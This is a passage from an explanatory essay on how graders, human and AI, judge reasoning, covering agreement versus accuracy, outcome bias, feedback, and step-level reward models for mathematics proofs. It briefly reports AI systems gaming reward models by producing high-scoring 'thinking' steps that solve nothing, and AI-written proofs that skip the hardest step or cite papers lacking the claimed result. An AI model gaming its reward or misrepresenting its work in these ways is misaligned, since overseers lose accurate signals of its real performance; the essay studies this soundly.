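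Later reviews support Goldberg's main result. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, models of judges would have had an average accuracy of 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that the models did better, and that their advantage was larger when accuracy was measured against an objective standard than against a subjective one or a test score. People who grade essays or research ideas may therefore gain less from such models.

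### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, as an employer with no outcome data would have to. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and agreement with the group average was only slightly more useful. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group, while models of those who agreed less were either much more accurate or much less. An employer who dismissed the psychologists who disagreed with their colleagues would therefore lose some of the best judges as well as some of the worst.

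Companies often check graders in just this way, as GlobalLogic did with its second raters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring inter-rater agreement, states that the consistency of human judgments "determines the validity of datasets and evaluations". That is too strong, as the lens model equation shows if a second grader's scores take the place of the results:

agreement = *G*₁₂ · *R*₁ · *R*₂ + *C*₁₂ · √(1 − *R*₁²) · √(1 − *R*₂²)

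Here *G*₁₂ is the match between the two graders' weights, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their consistencies, and *C*₁₂ is whatever they share beyond the listed cues. The equation has no term for the results. Suppose both graders score plans entirely by how confident they sound, with perfect consistency. Their agreement is 1, but if confidence has no linear relation to success, the accuracy of both is 0. Two graders with exactly the right weights could also agree perfectly, but if *R*ₑ were 0.05, their accuracy would be only 0.05.

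Low agreement between graders can reveal a problem, although high agreement can't rule one out. If two graders' scores correlate at only 0.2, their accuracies can't both be above about 0.77, because two sets of scores that closely followed the same results would also be similar to each other.

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when people tend to make the same mistake. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) analyzes this for AI systems that answer the same question worded in several ways. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the errors, then an answer with more than 50% support must be right. If one wrong answer can account for all the errors, even near-unanimous support doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Graders who trained on the same guidelines, or who all admire the same style of writing, could easily share a mistake in this way.

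A grader's agreement with herself has the same weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings, but they won't measure what the developer wanted to measure. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested small AI models as judges and reports an extreme case. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% when it scored each response three times, but its scores for mathematics had a correlation of 0.026 with human ratings. Today's best models would presumably do much better at mathematics, but their consistency alone wouldn't prove it.

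Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers who study professionals in the field usually rely on peers' opinions to identify experts, but also want evidence that those opinions reflect objective success. Firefighters who say that a certain captain would have stopped a fire sooner have seen how far other fires spread, but most graders have no comparable evidence to support their opinions of other graders.

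### What a scoring rule can and cannot do

If people apply good strategies unevenly, a written rule for combining cues should help. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinicians' judgment with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed little difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

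Fitting such a formula usually requires past outcomes, which graders of strategy or research lack. But *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* argues that linear models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition even when their weights are guessed or all equal, rather than fitted to past outcomes. Someone still has to know which cues matter and whether each is a good or a bad sign.

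In the lens model, a fixed rule raises consistency to 1. It improves *G* only if its weights are better than the grader's, and it can't make the listed cues more predictive. It also discards whatever the grader knew beyond those cues. Suppose the grader in the worked example has some of this extra knowledge, with *C* = 0.2. When *R*ₑ is 0.9, the knowledge raises her accuracy from 0.58 to 0.63, but a rule that applied her own weights perfectly would still be more accurate, at 0.72. When *R*ₑ is 0.3, it raises her accuracy from 0.19 to 0.31, and the rule would reach only 0.24. A rule is therefore most likely to do harm when the listed cues predict little and the grader has noticed something else that matters.

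This is a real possibility for experts. *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks done by Karelaia and Hogarth's experts and 0.03 in tasks done by novices. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find or assess the cues themselves were less consistent but more accurate (0.62) than judges whose cue values came from a researcher (0.46). A rubric is closer to the second case, because its author has chosen the cues in advance. The two groups of tasks differed in other ways, so how judges got the cues may not explain the whole gap.

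A rule also standardises less in grading an argument than in interpreting a personality test. Goldberg's psychologists received 11 numbers, but a grader has to produce her own, for example by scoring "evidence supports the claim" from 1 to 5. She may score the same argument differently at another time. The rule will combine her scores in the same way every time, but it can't make the scores consistent.

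### Where one error outweighs every merit

The lens model treats judging as adding up merits and faults, which is often a good approximation even when people believe they are doing something subtler. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites work by Berndt Brehmer and colleagues, who found that departures from a weighted sum usually account for only a small part of the variation in people's judgments. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the right answer depended on particular combinations of size, shape and colour. After training, one participant reached an accuracy of 0.84. An additive model of his answers reached 0.89, although the true rule was not additive.

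But a single false step can make a proof fail, even if the other nine are sound. Suppose that proofs have ten steps, each step has an independent 80% chance of being sound, and a proof works only if all ten are. Even the best additive rule would correlate at only 0.55 with whether the proof works. A grader who checked every step correctly would have an accuracy of 1, yet she would look inconsistent under the lens model, with an *R*ₛ of 0.55, because no weighted sum of the steps reproduces her verdicts. About 0.30 of her accuracy would come from the first half of the equation and 0.70 from the half containing *C*. Replacing her with an additive model of herself, as Goldberg did with his psychologists, would reduce her accuracy from 1 to 0.55.

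The additive rule does much better when errors are rare. With five steps that are each 95% likely to be sound, its correlation with the truth is 0.95. So an additive rubric could work well when a company tests it on short, mostly correct arguments, but be less accurate on long ones.

Human graders may make a similar mistake. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges were least accurate (0.51) in tasks where each cue outweighed all the lesser cues combined, and most accurate (0.66) where all cues counted equally. They suggest that people come to a task with simplified expectations, and that treating cues equally suits those expectations. Even in the lopsided tasks, the correct answer was still a weighted sum of the cues, so this is only indirect evidence about fatal errors. But it suggests that a grader could give too much credit for good sourcing and clear writing when a single false assumption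 should decide the grade.

Developers of process reward models, which score reasoning one step at a time, have faced the same problem. They need to combine many step scores into one, and *VersaPRM* (2025) considers using the average, the last score or the lowest. If a response scores 1 on nine steps and 0 on the tenth, its average of 0.9 beats a response that scores 0.8 throughout, but under the lowest-score rule it gets 0 and loses.

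The way step scores are combined can change what a system learns. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on the sum of its step scores learned to produce only "thinking" steps, which scored well but didn't solve the problem. When the researchers instead valued each step at the lowest score from that step onwards, training discouraged the first incorrect step most. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats an argument as wrong from its first error onwards, since later steps inherit the mistake.

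If an argument's grade is the lowest score among its steps, a grader who sometimes rejects sound steps will wrongly fail long arguments more often than short ones. If she rejects 2% of sound steps, and her errors are independent, she will fail about 10% of sound five-step arguments and 45% of sound thirty-step ones. A system trained on her grades would learn to keep its arguments short.

Many arguments outside mathematics give several reasons for a conclusion rather than a single chain of steps. A memo recommending that a company buy a rival might give four reasons, and if one proves false, the other three may still justify the purchase. But if all four depend on the same estimate of the market's size, an error in that estimate could undermine the whole proposal. The grader has to work out how the reasons depend on one another before she can decide whether to add up their merits or judge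 the argument by its weakest reason.

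## What feedback must be like before a grader can learn from it

A grader who gives the wrong weight to confidence or good sourcing will correct this only if something shows her the mistake. People use "feedback" to mean three quite different things, and she can learn different lessons from each.

| Feedback | Example | What a grader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The product launch she approved lost money | Whether the cues she relies on go with success, once she has seen many outcomes |
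| A gold label, which is an answer that a trusted source fixed in advance | An expert had already marked step 4 as the mistake | What the expert knows |
| Agreement | Her supervisor gave the same plan three points fewer | How other people apply the guidelines |

Only outcomes are direct evidence of whether a cue is valid. But a gold label comes closest to the rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, because it can arrive within seconds and have a clear meaning. Its value depends on its source. A proof's label can come from a machine's check of every line, but a business plan's label usually comes from somebody's opinion, and a grader who learns to match it has learned to predict that person's judgment.

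Some gold labels only record agreement among annotators. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that tests the models trained to score AI responses, built a "golden set" from comparisons in which all three annotators preferred the same answer. It used the set to check AI judges, but a company could easily train human graders on one like it. If each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and they err independently, all three will agree on 37% of the pairs and be right about 93% of those. But if they all tend to favor confident prose, the labels will have the same bias. The set also leaves out the pairs that annotators disagree about, which are probably the ones a new grader most needs help with.

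When graders disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained to grade business-school cases scored the same AI responses using different rubrics. On one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. If they had met to agree on a score, they would have learned mainly about one another's priorities.

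Researchers and companies often use these checks more to choose graders than to teach them. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluated AI feedback on fiction, required annotators to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After each batch, the researchers checked agreement rates and time spent. They replaced about 360 responses from people who failed the checks. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it doesn't test whether the experts are right. Larrick and Feiler describe an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps even eloquently, about the stars, although her predictions have no connection with events. She would pass a quiz written by other astrologers because it would measure her agreement with them, not her accuracy.

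### How many outcomes a grader needs

For plans, forecasts and policies, a grader needs outcomes, or labels from someone who has studied them. Delay is an obvious difficulty, though research on students is mixed on how much it matters. In *The Influence of Feedback Content and Feedback Time on Multimedia Learning Achievement*, students who got immediate feedback scored higher than those who waited, but timing explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. *The Impact of Prompts and Feedback on the Performance* cites research in which delayed feedback worked better for higher-order learning. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), timely feedback was the best predictor of a change in what surgical trainees did, while encouraging feedback was associated with a spoken acknowledgement but no change in what they did.

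A grader of five-year plans waits much longer for feedback than a student who takes a quiz. By the time a plan's outcome is known, she may have forgotten why she liked the plan, and many other things will have affected the outcome. Larrick and Feiler point out that an emergency doctor sees the immediate results for a patient but not the long-term ones. Even if she heard about those later, they would partly reflect other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behaviour.

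Chance is the larger obstacle. Suppose that plans which consider how rivals will respond succeed 60% of the time, and plans which don't succeed 50% of the time. That would be a useful cue, and the standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how many outcomes a grader would need in order to detect it:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of plans needed in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the feature makes no difference, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. So:

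*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 384

She needs about 384 plans with the feature and 384 without it. If she learns the outcomes of 20 plans a year, this will take her about 38 years. Larger differences are much easier to detect.

| Success rate with the feature (50% without it) | Plans needed in each group | Years at 20 outcomes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,560 | 156 |
| 60% | 384 | 38 |
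| 70% | 90 | 9 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 |
| 90% | 17 | 2 |

In practice she will form an opinion long before then. After one year, with ten plans of each kind, there is about a 25% chance that the plans with the feature did worse, and a 16% chance that the two groups did equally well. She will also be watching more than one feature. If she tracks ten that make no difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test.

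The formula is a strict standard, since a grader doesn't need 80% power to adjust a weight slightly. A detailed outcome also contains more information than a bare success or failure. If a plan predicted that a rival would cut its prices, and the rival did, the grader has learned something about that step even if the plan failed for another reason. But an experienced grader who has seen a few dozen outcomes probably has much less evidence than she thinks. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose the sample size for an experiment by intuition and did it badly, even though they knew the rules.

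Graders could reach 768 outcomes much sooner by pooling them. Thirty-nine graders who each got 20 outcomes a year would have enough after one year. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and medicine depends on it because students learn from thousands of past studies before they see patients. But someone has to record the features and results, then tell the graders about patterns that none of them could have seen alone.

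### Outcomes that a grader never sees

Even a long record will mislead a grader if it covers only the plans she approved. A hiring manager has the same problem when she never sees how rejected candidates would have done. Larrick and Feiler recount that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described this problem in 1978. To know whether a cue predicts success, the manager has to compare people who have it with people who don't, but she has rejected many of those who don't.

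Suppose that an AI system writes 100 plans, of which 70 would succeed. A grader with no skill approves 20 of them at random.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 approved plans | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 80 rejected plans | 56 | 24 | 70% |

She sees only the top row, where 14 of the 20 plans she chose worked, which looks like good judgment. She never learns that about 56 of the plans she rejected would also have worked, so her experience gives her no reason to change how she grades.

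A skilled grader could easily have a worse record. Suppose she sees 100 harder plans, of which only 30 would succeed. She approves 20, and 10 of them succeed, so her success rate is 50%. Of the 80 she rejects, 20 would have succeeded, or 25%. Her approved plans are therefore twice as likely to succeed as those she rejects. An employer who compared the two graders only by their approved plans would keep the less skilled one.

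AI training could make the missing cases harder to recover. A hiring manager who wrongly distrusts some kind of candidate keeps receiving applications from such candidates. But if a grader keeps marking down a certain kind of plan, training makes the system less likely to write it, and eventually there may be few examples left to test.

Sometimes a grader sees only part of an outcome. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who have to learn how much of a product customers want. If some stock is left at the end of the month, the manager knows exactly what the demand was. If everything sold, she knows only that demand was at least as high as her order. Over time, managers come to underestimate demand, even when they understand supply chains and have incentives to be accurate. Something similar happens when a ten-step plan fails at its second step. The grader learns that this step was weak,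 but steps three to ten are never tested, so she may keep approving the same mistakes in them.

Finally, a judgment can change the outcome that is supposed to test it, as it did for the physician who spread typhoid. Suppose that approval brings a plan extra money and staff, which raise its chance of success from 50% to 70%, while other people carry out the rejected plans without that help. A grader who approved plans at random would find that 70% of the plans she approved succeeded, compared with 50% of those she rejected. Even with no missing cases, she would mistake the effect of the extra resources for her own skill. A warning can instead make a correct judgment look wrong. If a grader says that a contract will lead to a lawsuit and the company rewrites it, nobody sues, and her warning seems to have been unnecessary.

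### Why knowing the result can spoil a grade

Suppose a company solves all these problems and can tell its graders how every plan turned out. If it tells them before they grade the reasoning, their grades may get worse.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician knew the same facts in both versions, and the participants had been told to judge the quality of the thinking.

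Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They accept that results are sometimes relevant. If a decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result may be a sign that she ignored a warning, which is why governments investigate accidents more often than successes. Results can also improve a judge's estimate of the odds in later decisions of the same kind. The experiment removed both reasons for considering the result by giving participants all the facts and the probabilities.

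Baron and Hershey also used bets that depended on a roulette wheel, to rule out any suspicion that the physician knew more. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even when he had declined it. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

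Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions higher when they had turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that succeeded.

These were very small samples, but the main finding has held up in much larger ones. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, found averages of 1.66 and 0.88. The successful version in that survey seems to have stated a higher risk of death (8%, against 2% in the failed version), which should have made the decision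 look worse, so the true bias may be larger.

The replication gave less clear evidence on whether people break their own rules. Only 44 of its 705 participants said that outcomes should not count, and those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Most participants thought outcomes were important, though some may have been thinking of the possible outcomes and not the actual one. As Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, they used only one story and had no group that read it without an ending, so their results can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

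Experience may reduce outcome bias somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the bias is weaker among senior people in medicine, but they also cite a study in which professional basketball coaches tended to change their strategy after a loss, even one too narrow to mean anything.

A grader who has read a plan carefully should usually learn very little about its reasoning from one result. Suppose that well-reasoned plans succeed 60% of the time and badly reasoned ones 50%, and she thinks a plan is equally likely to be either. If it succeeds, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it was well reasoned from 50% to 55%. If it fails, she should lower her estimate to 44%.

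Outcome bias can harm training even when good and bad luck cancel out over many similar plans, because it favours plans that usually succeed over plans that are worth more. Suppose two plans cost the same, but one has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and the other has a 20% chance of earning $10 million. On average they earn $0.9 million and $2 million, so a company that can afford many such bets should prefer the second. A grader who marks plans down when they fail will mark down the better plan 80% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time. Averaging over more plans doesn't remove that difference, so a system trained on her grades would learn to prefer safer plans.

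One explanation of outcome bias is that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A grader who knows a supplier went bankrupt will probably think the plan needed more detail about suppliers. Baron and Hershey found signs of this when physicians had made the decision but not when patients had, so it can't be the whole explanation. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics, and their results support the view that the two biases affect judgments separately. If so, reminding graders that nobody could have foreseen a result would not be enough to make them ignore it.

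AI judges can have a comparable weakness. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that models often relied too heavily on a reference answer when grading, even if the reference was correct. When judges received biased supporting material, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell by 3.35%, compared with 1.27% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before it answers.

The process supervision that Stuhlmüller and Byun describe avoids outcome bias, because the manager reviews each proposal before anyone acts on it. The bias can return if a company revisits old grades after seeing the results, or asks experts to base a rubric on famous successes. A grader can still learn from results if she records her grade first and doesn't change it afterwards.

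### Whether explanations teach more than results

Most research on feedback comes from schools and workplaces. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, people who got feedback did better by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

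Kluger and DeNisi explain in a later summary that, on average, it did not matter whether the feedback was positive or negative. They concluded that feedback helps most when the task is familiar and the feedback contains cues that support learning and directs attention to the gap between the work and the standard, not to the person. Many of the messages graders get are probably less useful. If a platform tells a grader that her quality score has fallen to 82% and that she may lose access to the project, she learns about her standing but not which of her grades were wrong.

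A later meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It combined 435 studies of students and teachers. The average effect of feedback was 0.48 standard deviations after extreme values were removed, but 17% of all the effects were negative. The effect varied greatly with the type of feedback.

| Type of feedback | What the learner gets | Number of effects | Average effect |
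|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information about the task | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer was right, and usually the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | Corrective feedback plus help with monitoring one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

Wisniewski and colleagues infer that students benefit most when they learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time. For a grader, this suggests that "you missed that all four reasons depend on one estimate" would be more useful than "the correct score was 3".

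The figures are weaker support for this than they look. They compare different studies, whose tasks and pupils may also have differed, and results varied widely even within the high-information group. Helping pupils monitor their learning is also not quite the same as explaining the cues. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), which suggests that studies finding small effects were less likely to be published. Finally, a supervisor who explains what is wrong with a thirty-year policy forecast may not know the right answer, unlike a teacher who explains a mistake in fractions.

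Explaining the cues to people still has a large practical advantage over waiting for them to learn from results. New neonatal nurses, for example, could learn the early signs of infection from a course. Larrick and Feiler add that people who try to learn from experience without this help often attend to the wrong cues and remember their cases selectively.

But clear explanations also teach false cues effectively. Doctors taught one another bloodletting for centuries, and a student who got prompt, detailed comments on his technique would have become very good at it. Larrick and Feiler give a more recent example from finance, where firms widely adopted an elegant formula for estimating how far the risks of different investments were related. The formula took too little account of how one mortgage failure could lead to others. A company can likewise teach its graders in an afternoon to reward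 plans that consider how rivals will respond, but somebody still has to collect the 768 outcomes to find out whether such plans succeed 60% of the time and not 50%.

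## Grading steps in mathematics, where answers can be checked

People who grade mathematics have several advantages over people who grade business plans. Whether a step follows from the earlier ones doesn't depend on the year or on what rival firms do, so a grader can keep using cues she learned long ago. Many problems have a known answer, and she can see within seconds whether a solution reached it. She can also check the solutions she rejects as easily as the ones she approves.

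But a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. DeepMind researchers gave an AI system a problem in which a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels and has 80 feet to go. The system wrote that the boat took in 0.2 litres for every ten feet, instead of every foot, and still gave the right answer of 16 litres. Someone has to read the steps to catch such mistakes.

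### How OpenAI trained its graders

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human grades for individual steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Graders marked a step positive if it was correct and helped solve the problem, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. In nearly all of the work, they stopped grading a solution at the first negative step.

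Before the main phase, each grader labelled 30 screening questions on which researchers had already marked the mistakes, and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more check questions into the ordinary work. They removed graders whose quality dropped too far, and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

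These graders got much better feedback than the GlobalLogic raters described. The gold labels still came from people, but a researcher who marks a line of algebra as wrong can prove it by redoing the algebra. The paper doesn't say whether graders found out which of their own labels were wrong or received only general lessons.

OpenAI's thirty-question test is also reasonably strict. An earlier DeepMind study used only four questions, and candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three. Someone who is right half the time would have a 31% chance of passing DeepMind's test and about a 0.3% chance of passing OpenAI's. Even so, only 21 of DeepMind's 91 candidates passed.

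OpenAI made grading easier by giving graders the correct final answer. Only about 14% of the solutions they saw reached it, because the researchers mostly selected wrong solutions that looked convincing. Graders therefore usually knew that a solution contained a mistake and only had to find it, whereas someone who grades a policy proposal has no correct answer to compare it with.

*VersaPRM* cites an estimate that the PRM800K dataset is about 80% accurate. This could mean that graders mislabelled at least one step in about one solution in five. If so, and if errors are independent, they still labelled roughly 98% of individual steps correctly, since each solution has about 11 labelled steps and 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80.

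### What the step grades achieved

In the first study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained AI systems on primary-school problems like the one about the boat. Systems trained on final answers got about as many answers right as systems trained on worked solutions. But when the best system trained directly on final answers got an answer right, its solution contained a faulty step 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best system trained on step grades.

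Uesato and colleagues also reduced such faults without human step grades. They trained a reward model, which scores a system's attempts, using only final answers. It still learned to favour sound steps, and a system trained on its scores had a fault rate of 5.5%. The researchers thought this result might be specific to the problems they used.

The fault rates are also less certain than they look, because graders often disagreed about solutions with correct answers. The 12.4% rate is an average. It would be 2.1% if a solution counted as faulty only when both graders objected, and 22.8% if one objection were enough. Under the same two rules, the 3.8% rate would be 0.5% and 7.1%.

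Two graders gave the same verdict on 87% of these solutions, which sounds high. But most of the solutions were sound, so graders who approved nearly everything would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was only 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. On the training problems, where the final answer was usually wrong, graders agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer often comes from a fairly obvious mistake, while a faulty step in a solution with the right answer can be subtle.

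Lightman and colleagues had step grades for 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560. They trained one reward model on these grades and another on final answers. For each exam question, an AI system wrote 100 solutions and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. They also tried taking the most common answer.

| Exam (number of questions) | Chosen by the model trained on steps | Chosen by the model trained on final answers | Most common answer |
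|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, school mathematics competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the kind of grade. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained every model on the same solutions and used their large reward model in place of human graders. Step grades again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because they had so few step grades.

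Lightman and colleagues cautioned that nobody knew how far these results would extend beyond mathematics. *VersaPRM* later took a reward model trained on PRM800K and tested it in 14 subjects, using its scores to weight a vote among 16 attempts at each question. This raised accuracy over an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by only 0.35 in law and 0.2 in history. Further training on step labels from many subjects helped considerably in law. However, the AI model that wrote those labels had access to the correct answers, which lawyers seldom have.

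### Step labels without human graders

Human step grades are expensive, and researchers soon found ways to do without them. One is to have an AI system finish the solution many times from each step. A step counts as sound if the system reaches the right answer about as often when it starts after the step as when it starts before it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that this measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step still counts as sound if the system usually recovers from it.

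The labels are also noisy. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method to train systems that write software tests. They ran eight continuations from each point and marked a step as bad if the success rate fell below 90% of its previous level. If a harmless step leaves the chance of success at exactly 50%, the eight continuations from after the step will still have fewer successes than the eight from before it about 40% of the time, by chance, and the step will be marked as bad. Gan and colleagues also asked an AI judge about every step, and kept only the solutions where the judge agreed with all the labels.

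Other researchers rely on AI judges alone. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Repeating the check, like averaging human grades, removes only random errors.

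Giving the judge the correct answer helped, but less than taking the majority verdict from repeated checks. Rahman and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested how well the models found the first mistake in a solution. The scores, out of 100, were 63.9 with labels from a single check, 66.4 when the judge knew the answer, and 67.5 with the majority verdict. A judge that knew the answer tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't, much like people who judge a surgeon's decision by whether the patient lived. In *VersaPRM*, labelling became far worse when the researchers removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps. For solutions that the judge had called correct, its agreement with the researchers fell from 83% to 7%. Because both were removed at once, the missing answer may not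 have caused the whole drop.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model to pick the most plausible place for the first mistake in a solution, without using human grades or correct answers. They used the probabilities a language model assigned to the labels "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, and scored several solutions together. The reward model chose among finished solutions about as well as reward models trained on human grades. Systems trained on its scores sometimes learned to earn high scores without reasoning better, but less often than systems trained on scores from a reward model that had learned from correct labels.

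A few groups have audited their AI-written labels by hand.

| Study | What the AI model labelled | What the researchers checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VersaPRM* | Solutions to questions in 14 subjects | 90 solutions | 83% of those labelled correct, 70% of those labelled incorrect |
| Rahman and colleagues | Steps in mathematics | 788 steps | 89% |
| Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step* | Steps in answering factual questions with a search engine | 50 attempts | 84% |

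These audits are small, and in each case the researchers checked labels they hoped were good. They treated their own judgments as correct, so some of the disagreements may be their mistakes. If PRM800K is only 80% accurate, good automatic labels may already be about as reliable as those of paid graders.

Kim and colleagues also had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 steps. The two models agreed well about final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but barely more than chance about reasoning steps (0.12). There were only 50 reasoning steps, and the models had to judge whether each added useful information, which is harder than checking whether an equation balances.

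### When experts grade whole proofs

Many university and research problems ask for a proof, so they have no final number to compare with an answer key. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently graded 180 AI-written solutions to university problems. The experts agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time. When both rejected one, they chose the same step as the first mistake only 52.8% of the time, though their choices were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time.

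*IMProofBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for research-level problems. Two graders nearly always agreed on whether the final result was correct, but they agreed less often on whether the logic was.

| What the graders had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Where the first mistake is, in primary-school problems with mostly wrong answers (Uesato and colleagues) | 92% |
| Whether to accept a solution to a university problem (Fang and colleagues) | 89.4% |
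| Where the first mistake is, in university problems that both experts rejected (Fang and colleagues) | 52.8% |
| Whether the final result is right, in research-level problems (*IMProofBench*) | 93.7% |
| Whether the solution contains incorrect logic, in research-level problems (*IMProofBench*) | 66.7% |

Some of the extra graders in *IMProofBench* knew less about the problems than its usual graders do, so the last figure may be too low. Still, the main advantage of process supervision over outcome supervision is that it shows exactly where a solution went wrong, and experts seem to agree least about that when the mathematics is hard. For example, a proof might make a vague claim in step 3 and use it in a false sense in step 5. Two experts would both reject the proof, but either step could count as the first mistake.

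The most careful grading of research-level proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems whose solutions had never been published. About 30 experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs as they would for a journal. Each proof had two or three referees, who weren't told which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, the referees judged at least one proof to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions.

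The referees repeatedly found proofs that covered the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes with the claim that it followed from "standard arguments". Other proofs cited papers that did not contain the result they were cited for. One relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. A grader who gave equal credit for each sound step would have scored some of these proofs highly.

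The referees sometimes disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which reused their reports to test AI judges, dropped one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 proofs. Many of the disagreements were probably mild. For example, one referee asked for minor revisions to a proof because of unclear wording, while another called the same proof essentially flawless.

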